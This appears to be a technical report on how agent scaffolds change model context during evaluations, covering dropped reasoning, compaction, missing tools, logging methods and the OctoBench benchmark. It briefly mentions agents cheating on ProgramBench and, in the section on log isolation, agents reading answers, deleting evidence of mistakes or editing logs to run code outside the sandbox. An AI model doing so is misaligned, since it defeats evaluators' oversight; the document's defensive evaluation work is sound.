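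4. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using tools, that message started a new turn. The model then lost even the reasoning behind the work in progress.

Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The missing reasoning also prevented the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

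The change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Its evaluations did not reproduce the reported problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

An ordinary benchmark run would be unlikely to trigger this bug. The evaluation harness starts a new session for each task, sends requests one after another without long breaks, and closes the session when the agent finishes. Many coding benchmarks also contain only one user message, so even a run that sat idle for an hour might have no later turn in which the bug could appear. To catch it, an evaluator would have had to leave a Claude Code session idle for over an hour, resume it and continue for several turns. Testing through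 the API would not have revealed the bug, because the API itself was not affected.

Even a saved copy of the messages might not have revealed the loss, because the API carried out the deletion. The sign to look for was a setting in the request.

The same postmortem describes a second change whose effect Anthropic's usual evaluations missed. On April 16, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on April 20. Text that a model writes between tool calls becomes part of its later context, so the limit may have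 left the model with fewer notes to work from, even though it deleted nothing. Anthropic doesn't say whether this caused the drop.

### Old tool results

Command output and file contents can fill most of a long conversation, so scaffolds often cut them first. Some delete the oldest messages, while others keep the tool call and replace its result with a short notice. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the second method in the coding scaffold OpenCode. This version kept about 40,000 tokens of recent tool results and replaced older ones with the text "[Old tool result content cleared]". The model could still see that it had opened a file, and could open it again.

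On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine learning papers, this method scored about as well as ordinary compaction for every model compared. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) had compared the same two approaches on SWE-bench Verified, where hiding old results solved about as many tasks as summarizing them and cost less. With GPT-4.1-mini on 150 of the tasks, the solve rate was highest when the scaffold showed the results of the last 10 turns and fell when it showed the last 20, so old tool results can distract a model as well as help it.

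A scaffold that blanks an old tool result may also lose the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns developers that, starting with this generation of models, the API drops earlier reasoning if an application edits the conversation history, and blanking a result is such an edit.

### Compaction

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measures how much compaction hurts an agent's performance, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three. The researchers stopped a successful run after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and had one of 12 models shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then received the original task, the shortened history and an instruction to continue, with its files and the rest of its environment as they were at that point. It could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed.

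The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. It finished 68.5% with the best summaries, which came from Claude Opus 5, and 46.0% with the worst. If a summary left out earlier progress, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of actions. If the summary presented a tentative finding as settled, the agent tended to stop too early.

The drop from 100% probably overstates the harm. An agent that solved a task three times may still fail the fourth time, and the strict limit on actions leaves little room for detours. Compaction also came much earlier than it would in practice. The successful coding runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, far below the length at which a scaffold would normally compact.

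The comparison between types of tasks is more informative:

| Point at which the run stopped | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, with neither history nor summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

Search agents store most of their findings in the conversation, so they can lose more as the run goes on. Coding agents save their work in files, so an agent that found the half-finished code could complete well over half of the tasks even without any account of the earlier steps. The three rows contain different tasks, with only about 32 per row for coding, so small differences between rows mean little.

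Salle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with longer runs. They varied the token limit that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 and found no measurable effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, however, scored 0.38 on PaperBench with the lowest limit and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 or more. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the compaction summaries, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's showed no clear change. These results come from three papers, with two runs per configuration.

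A score can stay stable even when a summary of the agent's context omits a rule. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, under three rules against cheating: they may not copy the original, access the internet or derive their implementation from the original. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the scaffold's prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so an omitted rule rarely reappears. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The omissions do not explain the cheating in these runs, which began before the first compaction.

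Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions and found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary omitted 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its files, but it can't recover a request not to touch a folder that way. Benchmarks that score only the finished product will rarely detect this loss.

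Compaction can also raise scores, because a run without it may hit the context window limit and stop. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that runs often hit this limit on MCP-Mark, a tool-use benchmark, which lowered the model's score. *CompactionRL* (2026) found that using compaction during evaluation generally improved the performance of models not specially trained for it. The effect of compaction therefore depends on whether the run would otherwise have kept its full history or stopped before finishing.

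### Missing tools and files

A task may need a program, software package or file that the evaluator's setup lacks. If a program is missing from the container, the model gets an error when it tries to run the program. If a tool is missing from the list of tool definitions, nothing in the request shows the gap, and you can find it only by comparing the request with the task's requirements.

*Introducing Docent* (Meng et al., 2025) describes software from the research organization Transluce that searches agent transcripts for such problems. On InterCode, a benchmark of interactive coding tasks, it found packages that GPT-4o had tried to use but that were missing from the environment. Adding them raised the solve rate from 68.6% to 78%. Someone who read only the prompt files could have thought the model, the tasks and the scaffold's instructions were all correct.

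The problem also occurs outside InterCode. Kirgis and colleagues, who collected findings from several evaluation groups, report that adding missing tools frequently improves performance by more than 10%. On InterCode, the gain was 9.4 points, or about 14% of the original score. They also cite evaluations in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks. That figure includes mistakes by the agent, so it does not measure how many failures a better environment would have prevented.

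Some benchmark tasks leave out a tool on purpose. BFCL's missing-function tasks, for example, test how a model handles a request it can't yet carry out. Deleting Baichuan-M2's reasoning lowered its score by only 7.8 points on those tasks, compared with 64.7 points on the basic tasks. An evaluator who finds a tool missing has to know whether the omission is part of the benchmark's design before treating the result as an error.

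### How a loss can reverse a ranking

If every model lost the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same. But suppose that models A and B would score S_A and S_B with complete requests, and that missing context costs them L_A and L_B points. If A is the better model, it will still rank below B whenever

L_A − L_B > S_A − S_B

Suppose a rival to MiniMax's M2 scores 75 on Tau² through an interface that preserves the rival's reasoning. M2 would lead by 12 points if the evaluator sent M2's reasoning back to it, but trail by 11 if the interface dropped it.

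On BFCL, deleting the reasoning reversed the ranking of three of the models, which had all attempted the same pool of 200 tasks. With reasoning kept, Baichuan-M2 came first, GLM-Z1-9B second and Ling-mini third. Ling-mini's score was the same in both conditions, so deleting the reasoning from only Baichuan-M2's requests would put it behind Ling-mini.

In July 2026, a public dispute began over such a loss in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists an official score of 30.2% for that model, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points to two features of the official scaffold, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the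 reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude's 30.2%. But OpenAI used the public games, while official scores come from unpublished games held by ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark. The two sets differ in difficulty, so these figures are not enough to tell which model was better, but they show that the official 22-point gap could have come largely from how the evaluator called GPT-5.6 Sol.

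ARC Prize later ran its own test of the effect on the unpublished games with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while a second scaffold preserves the model's reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
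|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort made up for part of the loss, but even at the maximum setting the model scored 36 points lower with the standard scaffold. The standard scaffold also cost more, about $26,000 compared with $17,000. Both features changed together, so the test does not show how much each contributed.

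ARC Prize now reports results from the two scaffolds separately. Its co-founder François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if evaluators report them along with the cost. He acknowledges that using different settings for different providers may make the comparison unequal. Identical settings would not fully solve this, because developers give different advice. Li, Jia and colleagues note that OpenAI advises customers to send earlier reasoning back, while DeepSeek advises them to discard it.

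## How to record every model call

The prompt files don't show dropped reasoning or reminders that appear only after an error. To find them, an evaluator has to save each request the scaffold sends. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *OCTOBENCH* to test how well coding agents follow instructions. In 158 of their 217 tasks, the scaffold sent the model reminders that a user would not see.

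Evaluators can record a run at four points:

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold's own log | Events inside the scaffold, such as compaction or the start of a sub-agent | Changes made after the scaffold writes its log entry |
| A hook just before sending | The finished request and the steps that produced it | Changes on the network path and at the provider |
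| A proxy logger | Every request and response that passes through it, from any scaffold | The reasons for a change, tools running locally, calls that take another route |
| The provider's side | The final token sequence | Events inside the scaffold |

### Choosing a recording point

Most scaffolds already keep a log, which is often the only record of why the context changed. The log can show that the scaffold compacted the conversation or started a sub-agent, while the network traffic shows only a shorter request or a new conversation. But the developer decides what goes into the log. If a scaffold logs a command's full output and then shortens it for the model, the log contains text that the model never read.

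A hook is a point where a scaffold lets other software run. Pi, the scaffold on which Hagar built TRACE, has one hook before each model call and another after Pi converts the request to the provider's format. TRACE saves both the context and the formatted request, so an evaluator can check whether any text disappeared in the conversion. It also logs which memory the scaffold selected and how the scaffold turned that memory into text and inserted it, because the request alone would show only the resulting text. This method requires a scaffold with suitable hooks, and TRACE works only with Pi.

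A proxy logger works with any scaffold that lets the evaluator change the address it sends requests to. The proxy stores each request, passes it to the provider and stores the response. Ding and colleagues used one with the coding scaffolds Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. But the evaluator has to infer compaction from changes in the text, and sees the result of a local tool only when a later request includes it.

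Some proxies also change the requests. Inspect, the evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can run an outside agent such as Claude Code in an isolated sandbox and pass its requests through a proxy. According to UK AISI's *Agent Bridge*, the proxy by default drops settings such as temperature, the output limit and reasoning effort, because the agent chose them for the model named in its own configuration. It also drops nearly all the HTTP headers the agent sends, and it withholds tools that run at the provider, such as web search, unless the evaluator allows them. It logs a warning when it withholds a tool, because otherwise the model might seem to have chosen not to use it. An evaluator using a proxy like this should record requests both before and after they pass through it.

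For a closed model, only the provider has the final token sequence. An evaluator who hosts an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, controls the provider's side too. NVIDIA's *Model-call capture* describes a recorder for such cases, which runs in the model server of the company's NeMo Gym software. It stores requests, responses, token counts and errors but can't capture compaction, sub-agent structure or tool execution, which NVIDIA recommends recording in the agent, the tools or the environment. A proxy or server record of every call, plus the scaffold's log to explain the changes, therefore covers more than either alone.

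### The procedure

These steps assume a proxy logger. With a hook, only the first step differs.

1. Intercept the request. Set the scaffold's provider address to that of the proxy, and block all other routes from the sandbox to the provider. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a useful safeguard: the sandbox holds only a substitute token, and a proxy outside it replaces the token with the real API key. A call that bypasses the proxy then fails because it has no valid key.
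2. Store the request and response unaltered, apart from credentials, along with the time and the token counts. Include settings, errors and failed attempts. Keep labels outside the text too. OpenAI's API, for example, can mark a message as an intermediate comment or a final answer, and according to UK AISI's *Model Providers*, Inspect sends this label back in later requests. Write each record to disk immediately, so that a crash does not erase the run.
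3. Record both the model name that the scaffold requested and the one that the provider reported. TRACE saves both because a provider can change the model behind a name. The scaffold may also request a different model from the one under test. Claude Code, for example, makes background calls to a smaller model. Inspect's proxy sends these to the model under test unless the evaluator assigns them to another, and saves the original name in a field called `requested_model`.
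4. Give each run an identifier, and link each sub-agent's calls to the call that started it. NVIDIA's recorder reads the run's identifier from the address in the request. Timestamps can't replace these links because calls from parallel agents overlap. Label the grader's calls as well, so that nobody mistakes them for the agent's.
5. Mark who wrote each part of each message. The role in the request is not enough, because a single message can combine text from several writers.
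6. Compare each request with the previous one in the same conversation to find insertions and deletions.
7. Build a readable transcript from the stored requests, and link each entry to the raw record it came from.

If a provider streams a response in pieces, the logger should pass them on unchanged and assemble its own copy. NVIDIA's recorder does this, and if a stream ends early, it keeps the partial response and marks it as truncated. It also saves malformed requests in their original form, which is useful because a malformed request may be the reason an agent failed.

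### Comparing successive requests

Let M_i be the list of messages in request i, and let q be the number of messages at the start that M_i and M_{i+1} have in common. The comparison gives two lists:

removed = M_i[q + 1, …, end]

added = M_{i+1}[q + 1, …, end]

If the scaffold only appends, the first list is empty. The second begins with the model's response to request i, usually followed by tool results. Anything else in the second list is an insertion that needs an explanation.

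In the variant of the invented run with compaction, the second request contains messages 1 to 5. The third contains messages 1 and 2, the summary, the failed edit and the error message. The two requests share their first two messages, so q is 2. The removed messages are 3 to 5, including the rule about the vendor folder. Of the three added messages, the edit is the model's response to the second call, and the error is the result of the edit. If a model wrote the summary, the log should contain another call whose response includes that text. If there is no such call, the recorder missed one.

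This simple comparison fails if the scaffold puts the current time in its first message, because q is then 0 and the whole conversation appears to have changed. A program that aligns the two lists, as a diff tool does with two versions of a file, would report only one changed message. The comparison should also include the system prompt, the tool definitions and the settings, since the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning was visible in a setting.

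### Why the raw copy has to survive

Each request repeats most of the previous one, so raw logs are long and tedious to read. Ding and colleagues convert each run's logs into a single conversation with a list of tools and a list of messages. They merge the requests, remove duplicates and shorten long tool outputs and assistant messages, while trying to keep what their graders need. The conversion makes grading more stable, but it removes information needed to answer some questions about what the model saw.

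A merged conversation doesn't show which messages were in which request. It can contain the rule about the vendor folder once, with no sign that compaction later removed it. Removing duplicates can also hide how often, and when, a scaffold sent the same reminder. If a model follows a rule only after the fifth reminder, a transcript with a single copy misrepresents its behavior.

Shortening outputs during conversion can also mislead readers about what the model saw. In the invented run, the scaffold cut dates.py to 200 lines. Suppose the conversion then cuts those to 20. The transcript now has two cuts, but only the scaffold's cut affected the model. A reader might conclude that the model edited line 40 without having seen it.

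The raw copy can take up a lot of space. If every step adds d tokens, K complete requests contain

d + 2d + … + Kd = d · K(K + 1)/2

tokens in total. A run of 100 calls that each add 1,000 tokens produces 5.05 million tokens of requests, although the last request has only 100,000. Inspect reduces this by storing a repeated message once and referring to it from each request that contains it. UK AISI's *Log Files* reports that this and a newer compression method together make the logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller.

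This method keeps every request recoverable, unlike the merging in OctoBench. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, a program can have Inspect restore the full content when it opens a log. Without this step, the program may get references in place of long texts, and someone analyzing its output may wrongly conclude that the text was missing from the request.

Ding and colleagues do not include the full raw traces in their public data by default, and they acknowledge that this limits outside audits.

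### What common log formats store

Inspect has its own log format. The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) is a shared format for runs from different scaffolds. OpenTelemetry is a general standard for tracing operations through software, with naming conventions for generative AI.

| Information | Inspect | ATIF | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a request | `input` and `tools` of each model event | A sequence of steps, with optional token IDs for each prompt | `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.system_instructions`, if turned on |
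| Raw request and response | `call`, by default for only some calls | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Model name | `model`, plus `requested_model` for outside agents | `model_name` | `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Token counts | Usage data in `output` | `prompt_tokens`, `completion_tokens`, `cached_tokens` | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
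| Link to a parent | `parent_id` of a span | `subagent_trajectory_ref` | Parent ID of a span |

Inspect comes closest to a complete record. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the fields of a model event, Inspect's entry for one model call. They include the messages, tools, settings, output, errors and number of retries, and whether the answer came from a cache. These fields are Inspect's own representation of the call, and by default Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. The first few calls are enough to check the basic format, but compaction and step-limit warnings usually come later in a run. An evaluator who wants the raw version of every call has to turn on `--log-model-api`.

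Inspect also shortens some entries for storage. Its record of a sandbox command keeps only 100 lines of output, regardless of how much the model received. The input of the next model event contains what the model received. Settings can change during a run, so Inspect logs each change and has a function that computes the final settings. But for a call in the middle of the run, the evaluator needs the settings saved with that call.

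ATIF, a common format for agent trajectories, makes it easier to compare agents that keep different logs. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes how Harbor, a framework for running agents on benchmarks, produces ATIF files for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and others. For OpenHands, Harbor reads the scaffold's event files after the run and converts each event to a step. Harbor also has a program that checks the ATIF file for missing fields, wrong step numbers, invalid dates and broken references to tool calls. A file could still pass if a call was missing from the original log, because the program checks only the file's form.

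The Go programming language project (2026) publishes code that lists ATIF's fields. Each step has a source, a message and optional fields for reasoning, tool calls, results and token counts. Other fields give the number of model calls behind a step or mark a step as copied from earlier context. Because many fields are optional, two valid files can differ greatly in how much they reveal about the model's input.

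Conversion can also lose information. NVIDIA's *Module atif* describes an exporter that skips the event marking the start of a tool and takes the tool call from the model's response instead. If software changed the arguments before running the tool, the exported call would show only the model's original arguments. Another NVIDIA package has its own data type for a step's ancestry and stores it in ATIF's free-form `extra` field, which a program written for other ATIF files may ignore. The format also changes, so each file needs its version number. Harbor's documentation gives version 1.4 as current, while PyPI's *atif*, an independent package, implements version 1.8.

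OpenTelemetry records each operation as a span, with a start, an end and a link to the operation that started it. This suits agents with many sub-agents. In the 2025 versions of its conventions, the fields for message text are off unless the developer turns them on, partly because prompts can contain private data. A trace can therefore record every model call with exact token counts but none of the text the model read.

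### A summarized run in ATIF

A small test file shows how much can be missing from an ATIF record with no formal errors. The Go project's *Test Data* gives its origin as Harbor's own tests. The agent, Terminus-2, has to create a file called hello.txt containing "Hello, world!". Partway through, the scaffold summarizes the conversation and hands the task over. The main file has ten steps:

| Steps | Source field | Content |
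|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | The scaffold's instructions, the task and the terminal screen |
| 2–4 | agent | Commands that create a directory and two other files |
| 5 | system | A note about the summary, with references to three sub-agent files |
| 6 | user | Answers from another agent and an instruction to continue |
| 7–10 | agent | Commands that create and check hello.txt, then two reports that the task is complete |

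The source field does not reliably identify the writer. Step 1 combines text from the scaffold developer, the benchmark author and the environment, all labeled "user". Step 6 is also labeled "user", although a model generated the answers and the scaffold added the text around them. In step 9, the scaffold prompts the agent to confirm its decision to finish, and the file labels this prompt as an observation from the environment.

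The model's replies have also changed form. Under the instructions in step 1, the model must reply in JSON, a structured text format, with fields for its analysis, plan and commands. The file instead contains ordinary sentences beginning with "Analysis:" and "Plan:", plus a call to a function, `bash_command`, that does not appear in the instructions. The file therefore records how the scaffold interpreted the reply, so an evaluator investigating a formatting error would need the raw response.

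The handover involved a summary, a set of questions and a set of answers, each in its own sub-agent file. Only the answers appear in the main file. According to the answers, the two test files exist, hello.txt does not, and no errors have occurred. The main file doesn't list the messages in each request, so it is unclear whether the agent at step 7 could still read steps 2 to 4 or the summary.

The file gives token IDs for every agent step. In a real run, one could convert them back into text to see exactly what the model read. In the Go project's copy, however, every prompt has the placeholder IDs 100, 101, 102 and so on, which contain no information about the text.

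### Checking that the record is complete

A recorder can miss text without producing an error, so an evaluator needs independent evidence that the log is complete. Token counts are the easiest to obtain. Let B_k be the number of input tokens the provider bills for request k, and L_k the number of tokens in the logged text, including tool definitions. The provider may add a fixed number of tokens f to each request with tools and m tokens of formatting to each message. For a request with n_k messages, the unexplained remainder is

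u_k = B_k − L_k − f − m·n_k

The evaluator can estimate f and m by sending short requests with known text and different numbers of messages. Suppose f is 300 and m is 4. With invented token counts, the three calls of the date parser run might look like this:

| Call | Messages | Tokens in logged text | Expected additions | Billed input tokens | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3,200 | 308 | 3,508 | 0 |
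| 2 | 5 | 6,050 | 320 | 6,370 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6,400 | 328 | 7,148 | 420 |

The third request contained 420 tokens that are not in the log. If the scaffold wrote the log, it may have added a reminder after writing its entry, and a proxy's copy of the request would include that reminder. If a proxy wrote the log, something after the proxy must have added the tokens. A request with fewer tokens than its logged text would mean that something had removed text.

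Several details can make this calculation wrong. Anthropic's API separately reports input read from or written to its cache, so the evaluator has to add those counts to the ordinary input count. OpenAI's total already includes cached input. For models without a public tokenizer, the evaluator depends on the provider's counting service, which may give only estimates, so a missing rule of 15 tokens could easily go unnoticed. Even a remainder of zero isn't proof, because an insertion and a deletion of similar length can cancel out.

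A simpler warning sign, which needs no tokenizer, is a drop in the number of input tokens from one call to the next. This can't happen in an append-only conversation with one model. In the ATIF test file, the number falls from 1,700 at step 7 to 850 at step 8, with no second summary between them. In a real run, this drop would need an explanation, but here it probably reflects invented test values.

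#### Accounting for every call

The number of calls in the log should match the number of requests sent. For Inspect, the calculation is:

requests sent = model events + retries − answers from the cache

Forty model events with three retries and two cached answers should correspond to 41 requests. If the evaluator creates a separate API key for each run, the provider's usage report gives an independent count, although it may leave out failed requests. For OpenAI, Anthropic and several other providers, Inspect also saves the provider's identifier for each request, including retries, which an evaluator can use to ask the provider about a particular request.

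Token totals can also reveal missing calls. In the ATIF test file, the input tokens of the steps add up to 6,502, but the listed total is 7,802. The output tokens add up to 690, but the listed total is 1,030. The three sub-agent files probably account for the difference. Someone with only the main file would be missing a sixth of the input tokens and a third of the output tokens.

The recorder's own rules can also create gaps. NVIDIA's recorder is off by default. When it is on, it forwards requests that lack a run identifier but does not save them. If saving fails, it logs the failure and lets the model call continue. These choices keep an experiment running when the recorder has a problem, but they also mean a run can succeed with an incomplete record. An evaluator who needs every call should check for such failures before using the run.

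#### Planting a known string

As another check, an evaluator can put a unique, meaningless string in text that should reach the model, such as an instruction file, the body of a skill or the output of a tool, and then search the logged requests for it. Hagar's experiment with memories allowed a similar check, since the memory was supposed to appear exactly once in every request, and it did.

Asking the model to repeat the string makes the test more informative:

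| String in the log | Model repeats it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The text reached the model, and the recorder captured it |
| No | Yes | The recorder missed text that the model read |
| Yes | No | Something removed the text after the recording point, or the model failed to repeat it |
| No | No | The text probably never entered the request |

Placing one string at the start of a long tool result and another at the end makes it possible to check whether the result was shortened. Inspect, for example, cuts the results of many tools to 16 KB by default. If the raw request has both strings but the transcript has only the first, the text was cut during conversion to a transcript. If the raw request also lacks the second string, the text was cut before the request was sent, so the model didn't see it either.

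These tests belong in separate runs, because an odd string can distract the model or suggest that it is being tested. They also cover only the routes where the evaluator planted a string, so a log that captures instruction files may still miss a sub-agent's calls.

### What providers add, remove and withhold

Even a complete record of the network traffic doesn't capture what happens inside the provider's software. For example, it omits the text that Anthropic's API adds to requests with tools, although an evaluator can use the published token counts to estimate that text's length.

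A provider may also store part of the conversation. With OpenAI's Responses API, an application can send a new message with the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI supplies the earlier messages. A proxy then records only the new message and the identifier, although the model reads the earlier messages too. UK AISI avoids this by having Inspect's proxy reject such requests, so the agent has to send the whole conversation each time. With a proxy that accepts them, the evaluator would have to follow the chain of identifiers to rebuild the conversation from earlier records.

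Other options let the provider shorten the conversation. OpenAI's API has a `truncation` setting, and Anthropic's has a header that turns on context management, which can clear old tool results. Inspect's proxy forwards neither by default. This makes the record easier to interpret, but if a scaffold normally relies on either option, the evaluation differs from ordinary use.

Tools that run on the provider's servers add text to the model's context during a call. The model may ask for a web search, receive the results and continue writing before the scaffold gets any response. The provider can list the searches and results in that response, but it decides how much to return. The evaluator can't reconstruct any text the provider leaves out by repeating the search, because the results may have changed.

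Reasoning is often the largest part that remains hidden. OpenAI's API can return a summary of a model's reasoning and an encrypted version, which the application can send back. Anthropic's API has generally returned summaries since Claude 4. An evaluator can check whether the next request includes the encrypted block but can't read it. A readable summary in a transcript differs from the text the model wrote and may read again.

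Open-weight models make a more exact record possible. Their developers usually publish a chat template, a small program that turns the list of messages into one text with special tokens between the parts. Templates can also add or remove text. The template for Meta's Llama 3.1 inserts a knowledge cutoff date and a current date, and the one for Qwen3 omits reasoning from before the latest user message. A log of messages would lack the dates that the Llama template adds and include the reasoning that the Qwen3 template removes.

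An evaluator who runs the model can save the token IDs after the template is applied. Some model servers, such as vLLM, can return them with the response, and ATIF has had a field for prompt token IDs since version 1.4. The evaluator can decode the IDs with the model's tokenizer to read the exact input. Saving only the decoded text is less reliable, because different token sequences can decode to the same text, so encoding it again may not produce the original sequence. If another company hosts the open-weight model, the evaluator depends on what that company returns, as with a closed model.

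### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can read its log may find the answer to its task. An Inspect log contains each task's input, the expected answer and, for finished attempts, the score. Logs can also reveal that the run is an evaluation or show what other agents tried. If the agent opens such a file, the contents enter its context and the run no longer tests what the evaluator intended. An agent that can write to the log could delete evidence of a mistake, either deliberately or while cleaning up files.

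Write access to the logs can also create a security risk. When an evaluator retries a failed Inspect run, Inspect loads the task, agent and grader code named in the old log. UK AISI therefore warns users to retry only logs they trust. An agent that could change the names in a log might be able to run its own code outside the sandbox.

The logger should therefore save its records outside the agent's sandbox, under an account the agent can't use. Hagar's TRACE also hides its logging extension from the agent, so the recorder doesn't add a tool or instruction to the context. Inspect offers two ways to connect an outside agent. One runs the agent in the same process as Inspect, with access to the host's files and network, and UK AISI advises against using it with adversarial models. The other runs the agent in a sandbox, where a proxy accepts its requests and relays them to Inspect. Inspect runs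 outside the sandbox, so the evaluator can keep the log there.

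## Scoring a model only on the instructions it received

A grader with a record of every model call can check whether a rule was in the model's context before deciding whether the model followed it. Ding and colleagues, from Fudan University, Peking University and the AI company MiniMax, built the benchmark OctoBench on this principle and released it in January 2026. It measures whether coding agents follow instructions about how to work, such as naming conventions or a ban on emoji. Some of these instructions enter the context only under certain conditions, so the researchers use trajectories to "recover what the model actually saw".

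### From recorded runs to checklists

OctoBench has 217 tasks in 34 coding environments. The agents work in one of three scaffolds (Claude Code, Kilo or Droid), and each task has a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the agent's behavior. The checklists contain 7,098 checks, or 32.7 per task on average, and cover seven sources of instructions:

| Source | Tasks | Visible to the user | How it reaches the model |
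|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 217 | Fully or partly | System message |
| User's request | 217 | Yes | User message |
| Tool definitions | 197 | No | The scaffold attaches them during the run |
| Scaffold's reminders | 158 | No | The scaffold inserts them among the messages |
| Project instruction files | 117 | Yes, as files | Each scaffold loads them in its own way and may shorten them |
| Skills | 48 | Yes, as files | Sometimes only after a trigger |
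| Memory | 32 | Fully or partly | Files prepared in advance, plus the scaffold's memory functions |

The researchers wrote 72 tasks by hand and had a model expand them to 217. They then produced the checklists from recorded runs:

1. An agent based on GPT-5.1 attempts each task 16 times, while a proxy logger records its model calls.
2. GPT-5.1 reads each run and proposes checks for every source of instructions that it finds there.
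3. GPT-5.1 merges the 16 lists for a task into one and removes duplicates.
4. People and a model review the result, and the researchers inspect a fifth of the checklists by hand.

This method can find rules that are in no prompt file, because the reference agent's requests contain whatever the scaffold added. If a task is about a skill, the checklist always includes whether the agent invoked a skill, chose the right one and followed its workflow, even if no reference run shows this.

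About 79% of the checks concern formats, styles and policies. Most of the rest concern the programming work, such as whether the agent implemented a feature or ran the required tests. The scores therefore depend partly on how well an agent solves the task, although the benchmark is meant to measure rule-following separately.

Eight models attempted each task three times. Three judge models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) then read each run and decided every check separately. The main results are averages over the three judges.

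### The two metrics

Let N be the number of tasks, K_i the set of checks that apply in task i, and |K_i| the size of that set. For each check k, r_{i,k} is 1 if the agent passed and 0 if it failed. The share of checks passed, which Ding and colleagues call the check item success rate (CSR), is

CSR = (1/N) Σ_i [ (1/|K_i|) Σ_{k∈K_i} r_{i,k} ]

The formula first computes the share within each task and then averages over tasks, so a task with 20 checks counts as much as one with 40. The instance success rate (ISR) is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every check:

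ISR = (1/N) Σ_i Π_{k∈K_i} r_{i,k}

The product is 1 only if all the checks in the task are 1. In both formulas, K_i leaves out conditional checks whose trigger never occurred in the run. If a rule applies only after the agent opens a skill, and the agent never opens it, the check for that rule does not affect the score. K_i can therefore differ between two models that attempt the same task.

### Results by model and scaffold

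In the scaffold columns, the first number is the share of tasks with every check passed and the second is the share of checks passed. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Checks passed | Tasks with every check passed | Claude Code | Kilo | Droid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6 | 28.1 | 28.4 / 84.4 | 20.0 / 89.3 | 40.2 / 94.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9 | 18.2 | 18.6 / 82.8 | 16.5 / 87.0 | 15.4 / 92.4 |
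| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9 | 14.7 | 14.8 / 80.9 | 15.2 / 84.6 | 12.0 / 89.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1 | 14.7 | 16.7 / 80.9 | 4.4 / 80.9 | 7.8 / 84.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1 | 13.0 | 14.4 / 79.6 | 5.0 / 79.9 | 8.7 / 87.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4 | 12.7 | 13.9 / 80.1 | 7.0 / 80.2 | 7.7 / 84.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 80.3 | 9.8 | 11.0 / 79.9 | 4.5 / 81.5 | 3.4 / 84.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.8 | 9.7 | 10.8 / 79.2 | 3.7 / 80.8 | 5.2 / 85.4 |

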